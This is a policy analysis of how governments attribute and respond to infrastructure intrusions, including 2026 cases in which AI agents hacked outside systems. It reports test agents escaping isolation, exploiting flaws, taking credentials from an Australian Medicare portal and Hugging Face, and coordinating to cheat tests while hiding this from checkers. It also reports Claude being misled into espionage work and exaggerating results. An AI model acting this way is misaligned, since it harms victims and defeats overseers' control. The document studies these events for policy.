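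On 23 December 2015, hackers used their access to the networks of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies to open breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. They had been in the networks for at least six months. Staff restored power by driving to substations and closing the breakers by hand. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia within days, and in 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks.

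There is no sign that the blackout widened the fighting in eastern Ukraine, which had begun the year before. But Ukraine was the weaker side in that war and had few good ways to retaliate, so its restraint is poor evidence of how a nuclear power would respond to a blackout in peacetime.

### When AI does the hacking

The first well-documented state intrusions run mostly by AI came in 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against roughly thirty targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the intrusions succeeded. The hackers told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They also divided the work into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own.

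Claude did most of the tactical work, but people made the main decisions. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours mapping a target, finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it. A person then took two to ten minutes to review the findings and approve the break-in. People also authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take. The group could hardly have claimed that its agent entered these networks by accident, because its own staff had picked the targets and approved each important step.

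Claude often exaggerated its results, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the hackers had to check everything. A government that skipped those checks might overestimate its access and take the kind of risks that teams with access took in the nuclear war game.

Automation made this campaign easier to attribute in one respect. The hackers used a service run by Anthropic, an American company, which therefore had a record of both their requests and the agent's actions. A power company investigating Volt Typhoon had no such record. Within ten days Anthropic had mapped the full extent of the operation, banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and begun working with the authorities.

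Hackers who run their own tools do not leave that record with an AI company, and by autumn 2026 many had such tools. In July 2026 a Chinese engineer released Artex, a free program that uses AI agents to test a network's defences. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) lists several state groups among its users, including Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had earlier spied on American telecoms companies. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) notes that criminals use it too. By early November researchers had found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed on the internet, according to Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm*. Investigators who find Artex in a network therefore learn little about who put it there.

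The skill of an attack has also become a weaker clue to who is behind it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a political activist, several criminals and a Russian espionage group who each ran campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. The Russian group's agents tested its malware against security products and rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. In a separate case, criminals who had broken into an energy company claimed they could control the current in electric car chargers in customers' homes. An investigator who found that access a few years ago might reasonably have suspected a state. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) adds that agents can generate false signals, which may mislead the people trying to trace them.

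On the other hand, intrusions with these AI tools are hard to mistake for maintenance. Help Net Security describes a Chinese-aligned group whose Artex agents made more than 151,000 failed login attempts, at up to 2,900 a minute, and gained privileged access in less than three hours. Volt Typhoon, by contrast, tried to make its logins look like an employee's. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has found that such tools are fast but easier to detect, although it warns that later ones may be stealthier. For now, AI seems to make it easier to recognise an intrusion as hostile but harder to identify who is behind it.

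The government's part in attribution has also been less visible in the recent American cases than in Volt Typhoon.

| Operation | Suspected culprit | Who made the link |
|---|---|---|
| Claude used against about thirty targets, 2025 | Chinese state-sponsored group | Anthropic |
| Claude used to spy on Ukrainian and European targets, 2025–26 | Russian espionage group | Anthropic |
| Artex used against Microsoft 365 accounts, 2026 | Group aligned with the Chinese state | Microsoft |
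| Breaches at the CIA, FBI and US Agriculture Department, 2026 | Hackers linked to China | Unnamed US officials, in the New York Times |

The breaches in the last row became public in late 2026. Sambad English's *China-linked hackers suspected of breaching CIA, FBI systems using AI tool* summarises a New York Times report of 4 December, in which officials said they were now "more confident" that China-linked hackers were responsible. The hackers had entered a police database, the Agriculture Department's network and an unclassified system for analysing public information. None of the agencies had publicly named a culprit. In an alert on 30 November, CISA said it had responded to numerous incidents involving tools like Artex, some at infrastructure organisations, but it did not blame any country.

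The FBI issued its own warning on 5 December, saying that attackers had been using AI against several infrastructure sectors around the world since at least October. It did not identify them (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). China's embassy denied the allegations and called for new international rules on AI and cybersecurity (Hindustan Times, *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*). President Trump had played down Chinese espionage shortly before his November summit with President Xi, telling an interviewer, "We spy on China, they spy on us."

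So far, automation has not visibly made the American response harsher. Officials have issued warnings and technical advice, much as they did after intrusions by human hackers. But the systems in the recent breaches held information rather than controlling equipment, so spying is the natural explanation, and the president had a summit to protect. A government might react differently if it found the same tool in a dam's control system.

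According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the head of Britain's NCSC said the agency had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its supporting organisations in the year to May 2026, and believed about 75 per cent were linked to states. That is roughly three state-linked incidents a week, and Britain is not known to have responded to any of them with military force. The figures do not measure how often the agency is right when it blames a state.

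Most of those incidents came before the recent surge in AI tools. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, although they exploit familiar weaknesses. The agency also expects repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years, probably by Russia, China or other hostile states, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. If the agency is right, its investigators will have less time to judge each intrusion because there will be more of them.

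### What rivals may expect from the United States

A state that finds an unfamiliar agent in its grid will judge it partly by what its rivals have said they will do. In a cyber strategy published on 6 March 2026, the White House promised to adopt agentic AI "in ways that securely scale network defense and disruption". Just Security observes that the United States was presenting autonomous agents as tools for attack as well as defence.

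"Disruption" here probably means breaking up the networks from which hackers operate, and the strategy does not state that American agents will enter foreign power grids. But the published strategy would give a Chinese or Russian official who found an American agent in a grid reason to suspect that it was there for more than spying. Just Security notes that American cyber operations have recently supported military action in Iran and Venezuela, which would strengthen the suspicion.

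The White House will also give companies incentives to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks, TechRadar reports. Just Security points out that it is unclear how far companies could go or which laws would govern them. If a company's agent disrupted a server in another country, the government there would have to work out whether Washington had ordered, approved or merely encouraged the disruption, and Washington might find it hard to give a convincing answer.

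The administration also says that it will not confine its responses to "the 'cyber' realm" and will use every instrument of national power. TechRadar notes that this could mean sanctions and tariffs or military force. The threat may deter some intruders, but if the United States blamed the wrong state for an intrusion, that state could face more than a public accusation.

Rivals have reasons to doubt that the US cyber strategy will change much. Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026) finds that each of the strategy's six pillars mirrors earlier government policies. US Cyber Command has struggled to supply enough forces for its existing missions, and the Council on Foreign Relations doubts that it can support a war while also speeding up separate disruption campaigns. However, AI agents could ease that shortage, and a cautious rival would probably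 plan for that possibility.

### Secret responses and crises

The public record includes only the discoveries that someone chose to reveal. A government may remove a foothold quietly, leave it in place to watch the intruder, or retaliate in secret. The record may therefore understate or overstate states' restraint, depending on whether quiet removal or secret retaliation is more common, which nobody outside the governments concerned can say. We can reasonably conclude that discovering a foothold in peacetime seldom leads to open force, but not that it seldom leads to retaliation.

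The record also contains almost no evidence of whether states misjudged the intruders' purpose. In each case we know what the victim said about that purpose, but we do not have the intruder's orders to compare it with. Wang's remarks in Geneva are the closest substitute, and they seem to support the American reading of Volt Typhoon. We have nothing comparable for the Chinese and Russian cases.

The greatest weakness of these cases as precedents is that the governments had time to investigate. American agencies judged Volt Typhoon's purpose by comparing many victims and reviewing several years of activity, and they published their conclusion nine months after they first exposed the group. An official with one log and a few hours could not have seen that the hackers kept returning for passwords and never took documents. Hotlines and other channels might give such an official more time, but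 their record is mixed.

A crisis over Taiwan would be a much harder test. American officials have said publicly that China placed its footholds for such a crisis, so they would have a specific reason to interpret even a contractor's forgotten agent as the start of an attack.

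## How governments have reacted to unintended intrusions by AI agents

In 2026 AI companies disclosed that agents had broken into outside systems that nobody had told them to enter, unlike Volt Typhoon's hackers, who intruded deliberately. The best-documented case with a foreign government as the victim happened in Australia. It is the closest there has been to a real test of how one state interprets an unintended intrusion by an agent from another.

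### The Medicare portal

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, trains its models partly on research questions that should be answerable from published statistics. In June 2026, one question was how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, an Australian state. The model working on it was experimental and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which quotes the company at length, the model struggled to find the figure and began to do things that OpenAI had not authorised.

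On 23 November the Australian government gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the intrusion to between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June in Canberra, when it was still 18 June in California. The agent had already failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a website that publishes totals for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. When the site refused some of its requests, the agent found a flaw that let it run commands on the server without a password. It retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen any patient's records.

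Nobody in the Australian government noticed the intrusion, and neither did OpenAI at the time. The company found it only because another intrusion, at the technology firm Hugging Face in July, prompted it to review billions of past training and test runs. Its security team had recorded the Medicare case by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September and that they did not discuss the case. OpenAI later said it had spent the time between discovering the intrusion and giving notice of it "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

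The notice arrived on 10 September, in an email to a mailbox where the public can report security flaws to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff checked the mailbox once a day and opened the email on a Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived.

The tabled messages show that officials first treated OpenAI's email as a notice of "a security vulnerability", which is how OpenAI had described it. On Monday 14 September they began to check whether the flaw was real, and the agency's head of information security told colleagues about "a potential vulnerability". They confirmed the flaw on Tuesday and told the Australian Signals Directorate the same day. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that Services Australia did not ask OpenAI for more details until 22 September.

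Officials at first underestimated the event. The email told them that a model had run commands on their server, but it looked like the tips that researchers send every week, so they gave it the same priority. Their mistake did little harm, because the agent had left long before and no minister had yet decided anything. The case is also weak evidence about attribution, since the email that revealed the intrusion named the company responsible.

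Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI's email arrived. Albanese complained to Altman directly and announced the breach in New York on 24 September. In the days before, government staff had worried that OpenAI might announce it first. The announcement came 97 days after the intrusion. OpenAI took 54 days to find the intrusion and another 29 to send the email, and the Australian government took the remaining 14 to announce it.

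### How Australia responded

Albanese called the breach "obviously unacceptable", while Marles said its impact was "relatively minor". Both described it as a company's failure. They objected to what the agent did, but much of their anger was about the delay and the choice of mailbox. Information Age reported that the government set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation, and asked for urgent advice on whether to refer the case to the police.

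The damage does not explain why a prime minister became involved, since the Medicare portal held no individual records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists earlier Australian breaches, including one at the health insurer Medibank in 2022 that compromised the data of about 9.7 million people. The journalists Jose and Thomas reported that the Medicare intrusion could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, and it involved an institution that Australians value highly.

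Each side's account changed as it learned more. OpenAI said in its email of 10 September that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its later public statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. On the day of the announcement, Marles said that the agents' contact with three other government websites appeared "entirely normal". But OpenAI said in its statement a few days later that its agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health reporting system, and had tried unsuccessfully to get round access controls at the Institute of Health and Welfare. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* adds a fifth service, a record of bush fires in New South Wales, where a model had used specially written queries to extract details of the database.

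OpenAI disclosed most of this in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), where it also apologised and promised support for the agencies concerned and money for Australian cyber defences. Prime Minister Albanese then softened his tone, and Mediafax's *Compania OpenAI și-a cerut scuze public* quotes him as calling the company constructive and open. On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised again at a parliamentary hearing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Kwon concluded it is better to inform a victim early, "even with partial information", and that OpenAI supports compulsory reporting of such breaches.

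Australia also used the case in its diplomacy. Albanese cited the breach in a speech to the UN General Assembly, and three days before the announcement Australia had joined more than 20 other countries in calling for control of the most advanced AI models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026). None of the reported response was aimed at the American government.

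The rapid review covers what AI companies should have to report and whether existing laws are adequate. Its findings do not appear to be public. The Australian government planned to introduce an AI safety bill by the end of 2026 and pass it early in 2027. Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, said that incident reports should be prompt, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's had failed on these counts. The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI* reported that government sources thought early on that the company had probably not broken Australian law. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge, argued that governments should enforce existing laws against computer intrusion before writing new ones. Those laws were written with human hackers in mind, and a prosecutor might struggle to show that anyone at OpenAI intended the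 break-in.

### Hugging Face

Australia learned about the intrusion and who was behind it at the same time. Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its own systems and only later learned whose it was.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had tried to isolate the test environment from the internet and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents got out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold answers to the test, and broke in to look for them. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes much of the activity to an unreleased research model and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol, and describes the intrusion as an unintended result of the models' attempts to solve the test.

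OpenAI let three outside investigators work at its offices for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unapproved message board. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July to help one another cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents also tried to hide their cheating from the systems that checked their work.

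OpenAI had already seen a sign of the problem. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) reconstructs the events from a talk the company gave. Agents had been leaving one another notes in an internal software store since May, and on 4 July their activity overloaded the store and caused an outage. OpenAI deleted the messages, cancelled the stolen credentials and fixed the flaw the agents had used. Within days, agents had found another flaw and reached the internet. An operator can evidently notice an agent's misbehaviour and repair the damage without anticipating what the agent will do next.

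Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The breach had exposed internal datasets and user credentials. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* describes several days of speculation about the culprit. Meanwhile OpenAI, which was investigating what its agents had done, asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that they had used. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them, and OpenAI learned from this that its own agents were the attacker. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July, two weeks after the start of the period that the investigators examined, according to Geo News' *OpenAI and Hugging Face team up to fix security flaw* (2026).

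The Hugging Face intrusion is a better precedent for the engineer at the substation than the Medicare case. Hugging Face could tell that its intruder was an AI agent, but not who ran it or whether anyone had meant it to attack. Each company had part of the evidence, and they connected the parts because OpenAI asked a routine question and Hugging Face answered it. This took several days, even though the companies were in the same country and had no quarrel. A power company and a foreign AI developer might never have that conversation, especially if their governments were already in dispute.

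The American government's public reaction was limited. Fortune (2026) noted in September that no federal law required OpenAI to disclose the incident. Two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan says it refused to answer. The Australian intrusion had already happened by then, though OpenAI may not yet have found it.

### Other intrusions

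OpenAI's agents also hijacked a German wiki, and the European Commission confirmed in September that the company had sent it an incident report. According to Fortune, the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the worst ones within two days. The Commission would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company met the deadline.

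Google, Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their agents entered outside systems. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* covers the Google case in the most detail, reporting that a Gemini model gained access to the systems of three real companies during a security test in May 2026. If so, the problem began before the Hugging Face attack and affects more than one developer.

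In July 2026, an AI agent in a test by the UK AI Security Institute also reached a real software project outside the test. A foreign victim of such a test would have found the British government's AI agent in its systems, so it could not have blamed a careless company. The government would have said the agent was there by mistake.

The table compares the three cases with a known recipient of the report, whether the victim or an authority. The delays for the Medicare case are based on Australian dates.

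| | Medicare portal | Hugging Face | German wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | 54 days, by OpenAI; Australia did not detect it | At most 9 days, by the victim | Unclear |
| Notification delay | 29 days after OpenAI found it | OpenAI accepted responsibility 5 days after the victim's announcement | The Commission would not say |
| Who received the report | A public mailbox | Hugging Face, through a request to cancel credentials | European Commission |
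| Damage | Files, credentials and statistics taken, files written; no sign of access to patient records | Internal datasets and user credentials exposed | Wiki hijacked; extent unclear |
| Government response | Complaint to the chief executive, taskforce, review of the law | Letter from two members of Congress | Confirmed receipt of the report |

The harshest response came in the case with the longest delay, which was also the only one of the three in which the victim was a national government. Three cases are too few to show which of these factors explains the harshness, though Albanese's complaints suggest that the delay made matters worse.

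### If the victim were a rival's power grid

No government is known to have found a rival country's stray AI agent in its power grid, so any account of how one would react is an inference. Australia reacted calmly in the Medicare case, but the conditions were favourable. Australia is an American ally, the portal held nothing sensitive, and OpenAI disclosed the incident before the Australian government knew about it.

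The case could have gone very differently if the agent had entered a rival's grid company instead and engineers there had found its files the next morning, before any confession. Nobody at OpenAI knew about the intrusion for another 54 days. If the rival had asked Washington, American officials could have made enquiries and honestly replied that they had neither ordered the intrusion nor known of it. A standing line between governments, such as a US–China incident channel, can only pass on what one side knows. If investigators had then traced the agent to an American company's computers, the denial would have looked like a lie, and OpenAI's eventual admission would have seemed to prove it.

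The victim's records would not have helped much. In the Medicare case, they would show an intruder that was refused, looked for another way in, ran commands and took credentials. The intruder also created a small test file and read it back. On a grid company's server, that could easily pass for one of the test attacks that Buchanan and Cunningham treat as a sign of preparation. Albanese's description of an agent that "didn't accept 'no' for an answer" would fit a determined human hacker equally well.

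OpenAI's own files contained the innocent explanation: the agent had been looking for a figure on skin medicines. Human hackers rarely leave such direct evidence of their purpose. But a rival state would have to trust the company's copy of the files or send its own people to inspect them. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack, who came from American research groups, could inspect OpenAI's records because the company invited them. OpenAI would probably not give six days of access to investigators from China's Ministry of State Security, who would also learn much about an unreleased model.

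A rival government would also judge the company's mistakes more harshly. Australia seems to have accepted the changed account of the credentials as a correction, but a government that expected a cover story might take the change as evidence of one. A rival would also have less reason to confine the dispute to the company. Australia wants American AI firms to invest there, and it could question a senior executive in parliament. A Russian or Chinese ministry would have neither that incentive nor that opportunity, and it has read that the White House wants American companies to help disrupt adversaries' networks. It might reasonably hold Washington responsible for what an American company's agent had done.

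The physical consequences could also be worse. Some industrial equipment stops working when it receives an unexpected request, whereas a statistics website can return an error message. If an intrusion caused a blackout, leaders would want an answer the same day. In Canberra, the incident was reported to the signals agency five days after the email arrived, and the delay harmed nobody.

There are still reasons to expect restraint. States have found rivals' deliberate footholds in their power and water systems without responding with force, and a stray agent that is not trying to return would usually be less threatening. The agents in the Australian cases were looking for statistics, which a grid company keeps on its website and business network, several network layers away from the circuit breakers. The most likely case is therefore a break-in at a rival's data portal in peacetime, followed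 by a protest and perhaps a ban on the AI company's services. An intrusion would probably become dangerous only if the agent reached control equipment during a crisis and the explanation came too late.

Companies can shorten the wait for an explanation. OpenAI now blocks live internet access in the research environments involved and gives its models stored copies of web pages instead. It also says that its current monitoring would have caught the Medicare intrusion and alerted staff immediately. If that is right, the company could warn the next victim within hours, possibly before the victim notices the intrusion. But OpenAI stayed silent for 29 days when it already knew what had happened, because it wanted to finish its investigation before telling anyone. Better monitoring would not prevent that kind of delay, but a legal deadline might.

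Faster warnings depend on companies finding the intrusions. OpenAI found the Medicare case while looking through old records, and it is still reviewing its agents' tests as far back as November 2025. Some governments may have had similar intrusions without noticing, while others may have noticed and blamed a foreign intelligence service.

These cases do not show how often an authorised agent exceeds its instructions, because none of the agents had standing access to the systems they entered. They were models in training or under test, some with reduced safeguards, and they broke in from outside. Even for agents like these, the number of intrusions is hard to interpret without the number of runs. In an invented example, a review of 2 billion runs finds 100 intrusions, or one in every 20 million. At that rate, a company carrying out 10 million runs a day would still cause an intrusion every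 two days on average.

A maintenance agent at a substation does far fewer jobs than the agents in these cases, has narrower tools, and runs with its safeguards on. But it starts inside the control network, which those agents would have had to break into, so a smaller departure from its instructions could do more damage. The rate for research agents could therefore be higher or lower than the rate for maintenance agents, and finding out which would require the operators' own records.

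## When infrastructure failures are taken for attacks

In November 2011 a state intelligence centre in Illinois reported that hackers in Russia had destroyed a water pump. The pump had simply burned out, and the login from Russia belonged to a contractor whom the water company had asked for help. No AI was involved, but this is the clearest precedent for an unexplained AI agent on a substation controller. The contractor was trusted and had standing access, but officials who knew nothing about him mistook his login for a break-in.

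### A login from Russia

Jim Mimlitz ran a company that had helped set up the control system of the Curran-Gardner water district, near Springfield. In June 2011, someone from the district rang his mobile phone and asked him to check some data (Associated Press, 2011). Mimlitz, who was on holiday in Russia with his family, logged in, looked at the data and gave his advice, but did not mention where he was.

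On 8 November a district employee noticed problems with the control system, according to the state report quoted by Krebs on Security. A repairman checked the logs and found the June login, with Mimlitz's username and a Russian internet address. The repairman was a different consultant who presumably didn't know about the holiday, and the district reported the entry to the Environmental Protection Agency as a precaution (CIO's *FAQ*). Up to this point, nobody had claimed much more than the evidence supported.

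The Illinois Statewide Terrorism and Intelligence Center went further. In a report of 10 November titled "Public Water District Cyber Intrusion", it alleged that an intruder had used stolen credentials to break in from Russia and had switched the control system on and off until the pump burned out. A security consultant gave the report to journalists, some of whom described the event as possibly the first successful cyberattack on American infrastructure. The centre had connected two real events, a login and a pump failure, that were five months apart. In *Comedy of Errors Led to False 'Water-Pump Hack' Report* (Zetter, 2011), Mimlitz said that investigators had also assumed he would never have been in Russia.

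ICS-CERT, the federal team that then dealt with attacks on industrial control systems, heard about the report on 16 November. It asked for the log file and found nothing in it to support the story. It and the FBI then sent a team to the waterworks to interview staff, inspect the equipment and collect more records. ICS-CERT's *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011), published on 23 November, found no evidence of an intrusion and no malicious traffic from Russia. The correction had taken thirteen days. Mimlitz, who talked to the investigators for nearly four hours, said that "a quick and simple phone call" would have settled the matter. Someone at the district had asked him to log in, so the district probably already knew part of the explanation.

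A Senate inquiry later found that the intelligence office of the Department of Homeland Security had passed the false claims of a water pump hack to Congress and other agencies while the department was publicly rejecting them (Reason's *DHS Spread False Report of Hacking of Water Pump*). The office replied that it did not make "analytical judgments" about the quality of its information. It counted its report as a success because it had generated "interest", according to ACLU's *DHS Issued False ‘Water Pump Hack’ Report; Called It a ‘Success’*.

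Nobody with the authority to act against Russia is known to have believed the story, so the error did not become a misjudgement that could change what a state did. The stakes were also low, since the pump's failure affected no customers.

### Six days in November 2026

Fifteen years later, several large American systems failed within a week, at a time when hackers were using AI agents against infrastructure around the world. Federal officials were more careful than the Illinois centre had been.

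In the first failure, on 12 November, Microsoft's email and messaging services stopped working for millions of people, including British police forces and health service staff. LBC's *Microsoft ‘deeply sorry’ for disruption caused by major global outage* quotes the company's statement the next day that the cause was a network upgrade and was "not related to cyber or AI / agents". Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, gives a somewhat different cause, a hidden Windows defect that disabled servers when planned maintenance, rerouted traffic and peak demand coincided. Microsoft had evidently ruled out an attack before it fully understood the fault.

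On Friday afternoon, radar and communications became unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that guide aircraft across the United States. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control, stopped all departures while about 3,500 flights were in the air, and kept them stopped until 8:15 pm. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) calls it the longest halt since the attacks of 11 September 2001. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights but did not attribute all of them to the stop.

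The Rio Times' *Rubio Sees No Evidence of US Outage Hack* (2026), written by an automated newsroom, lists the failures that followed. On Monday 16 November, United Airlines had a technology failure and JPMorgan Chase had trouble with its online services. On Tuesday, Apple's storage and payment services went down, which the company attributed to an internal update. A classified internal network at the National Security Agency also went offline, which the agency attributed to routine maintenance.

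Six failures in six days can look like a campaign, but how surprising they are depends on how often such failures normally happen. If they occur independently, at an average of one a week, the chance that at least one week in a year will contain six or more is about 3 per cent. At an average of two a week, it is about 58 per cent. The average also depends on what journalists choose to report. United's failure, which delayed about 150 flights, might not have made the national news in a week with fewer other failures.

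#### How the explanation of the ground stop changed

The government treated the ground stop as a possible attack from the start. CBS News' *A timeline of Trump administration's response to FAA ground stop* reports that the FBI, Cyber Command and the Joint Chiefs of Staff were in contact with one another within minutes. Intelligence agencies searched for "chatter or pings" that might point to an attacker, found none, and provisionally judged a hostile act unlikely. But the cause was still unknown, and an airline source told CNN that the FAA "doesn't know yet what is going on" (Rediff, 2026).

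Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, said early on that there was no indication of an attack but that he could not rule one out. That evening he said there was "actually no cyberattack", but added that agencies were still checking and had ruled nothing out (AFP's *US lifts nationwide airport ground stop, cites old equipment, not cyberattack* (2026)). The two statements are hard to reconcile, and a foreign government listening for signs of retaliation could have relied on either.

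The transport secretary, Sean Duffy, blamed an overload of old switches and copper lines. He also said that no newly upgraded technology was involved, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What caused the national ground stop?* (2026). By Saturday he said instead that a contractor, L3Harris, had been replacing copper with fibre at a site in El Dorado, Arkansas, and that a router had flooded the network with more than 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. On Sunday he added that a second router, in Amarillo, Texas, which L3Harris had upgraded weeks earlier, had started sending data at the same time, and that investigators did not know why. *Transportation secretary still doesn't totally rule out that a cyberattack may have* (Ma, 2026) reports that the FBI was helping and that Duffy had not ruled out that it would find an attack.

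The companies then blamed each other's work. On 30 November L3Harris said that two types of router were incompatible and that the recent change to fibre had made the problem worse. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the maker of the new device, had already said that the device worked as L3Harris had configured it, with an unneeded feature switched on (AVweb's *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage*).

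In the latest analysis, presented to Congress on 1 December, the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, attributed the ground stop to improper configuration and a bad installation, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. The analysis was preliminary, and the agency was still evaluating it. A technician had tried and failed to install a router on 21 October. He returned on 13 November, unaware that a fault in the main fibre line kept the router from configuring itself properly. He forced the installation through, which set off a flood of signals on a backup copper line, and the flood spread across the country.

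The next day, Duffy instead told senators that L3Harris had misconfigured the router and had not monitored the network adequately. His department asked its inspector general to investigate the company, which welcomed the inquiry but disputed his claim that it had not handed over test logs (ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026)). The remaining disagreement is about who caused the accident.

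#### Was it the AI?

Three days before the ground stop, the FAA had extended an AI tool called SMART to the airspace of all 22 centres. Specialists in an office near Washington use it to predict congestion from flight schedules, weather forecasts and other data. They send recommendations to the FAA's command centre, which passes them to controllers to consider. ABC News' *Questions around FAA's new SMART AI system* (2026) reports that House Democrats had asked for an audit of the $875 million system a month earlier, partly because they feared it might invent safety information.

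Reporters soon asked whether the tool was responsible, and Mullin answered, "we're looking at that" (Jalopnik, *FAA's Nationwide Ground Stop Definitely Not Because Of New AI Air Traffic*). An unnamed FAA employee told a journalist that the problem had "AI type implications" and might also be a cyberattack (Hindustan Times, *FAA employee explains possible cause of nationwide ground stop on flights*). Asked about "rogue AI" at the evening briefing, Mullin said that nothing was certain but that it did not look that way (RedState, *Trump Gives Critical Update on What Went Wrong*, 2026). The tool's maker, Air Space Intelligence, had by then denied any connection, and the FAA and the transport department also denied one on Saturday.

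The suspicion rested on little more than timing. The denial was credible because the tool only gave advice, which people passed on at two points before it reached a controller, and it had no obvious way to flood a telecoms network. If the maker of an AI agent with standing write access to the routers had issued the same denial, nobody should have believed it until someone had checked the agent's records.

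On 18 November the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, told a House committee that the week's events were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes", and were neither coordinated nor the work of a state (The Korea Times' *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated*). Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, also saw "zero evidence" of hostile actors, but declined to speculate about whether AI had played a part. Some politicians were unconvinced, and Senator Rick Scott, a Republican, said Americans felt they were not hearing the whole story.

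#### Right for partly bad reasons

As far as anyone can tell, officials were right that the ground stop was not caused by an attack, but one of their arguments was weak. Mullin said that attackers typically claim responsibility and that nobody had done so, and President Trump reportedly gave the same reason. That reasoning applies to activists who want attention or criminals who want a ransom, but much less to states, since Volt Typhoon's hackers kept quiet in American networks for years. The lack of any technical trace of an intruder was better evidence, but the agencies had been looking for only a few hours.

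Officials also stood to gain from blaming old equipment rather than an attack. The day before the outage, the administration had asked Congress for $30 billion to modernise air traffic control, and Duffy asked for $50 billion on the night of the outage. Acton noted that staff who fear blame may prefer to suspect hackers, but these officials had the opposite incentive. They might well have made much the same statements on Friday evening even if a skilled intruder had caused the flood.

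The FAA could ground aircraft without knowing the cause, because grounding was the safe response to an accident, an attack or a faulty AI tool. It stranded many passengers but harmed no foreign state and gave investigators time. A government under pressure to retaliate has no such neutral option, because it must choose whom to punish.

### Other false alarms, and a missed attack

Solar Sunrise was the investigators' code name for the 1998 intrusions that American officials wrongly blamed on Iraq. It is the only case here in which the victim was preparing to use force against the suspect. Some of the traffic had passed through the United Arab Emirates, which seemed to support the suspicion of Iraq. Within weeks, investigators traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and an older hacker in Israel.

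Internet addresses misled people again in December 2016. One day after the United States expelled 35 Russian diplomats over interference in its election, The Washington Post reported that Russian hackers had penetrated the American power grid through a utility in Vermont. Fortune (2017) explains that the utility had detected connections to internet addresses on a government list associated with Russian hackers, but that those hackers were not the only ones using the addresses. US officials had apparently tipped off the newspaper before investigators could find out what had happened. The laptop involved was not connected to the grid's controls. As in Illinois, a preliminary report spread beyond the people who knew how weak it was.

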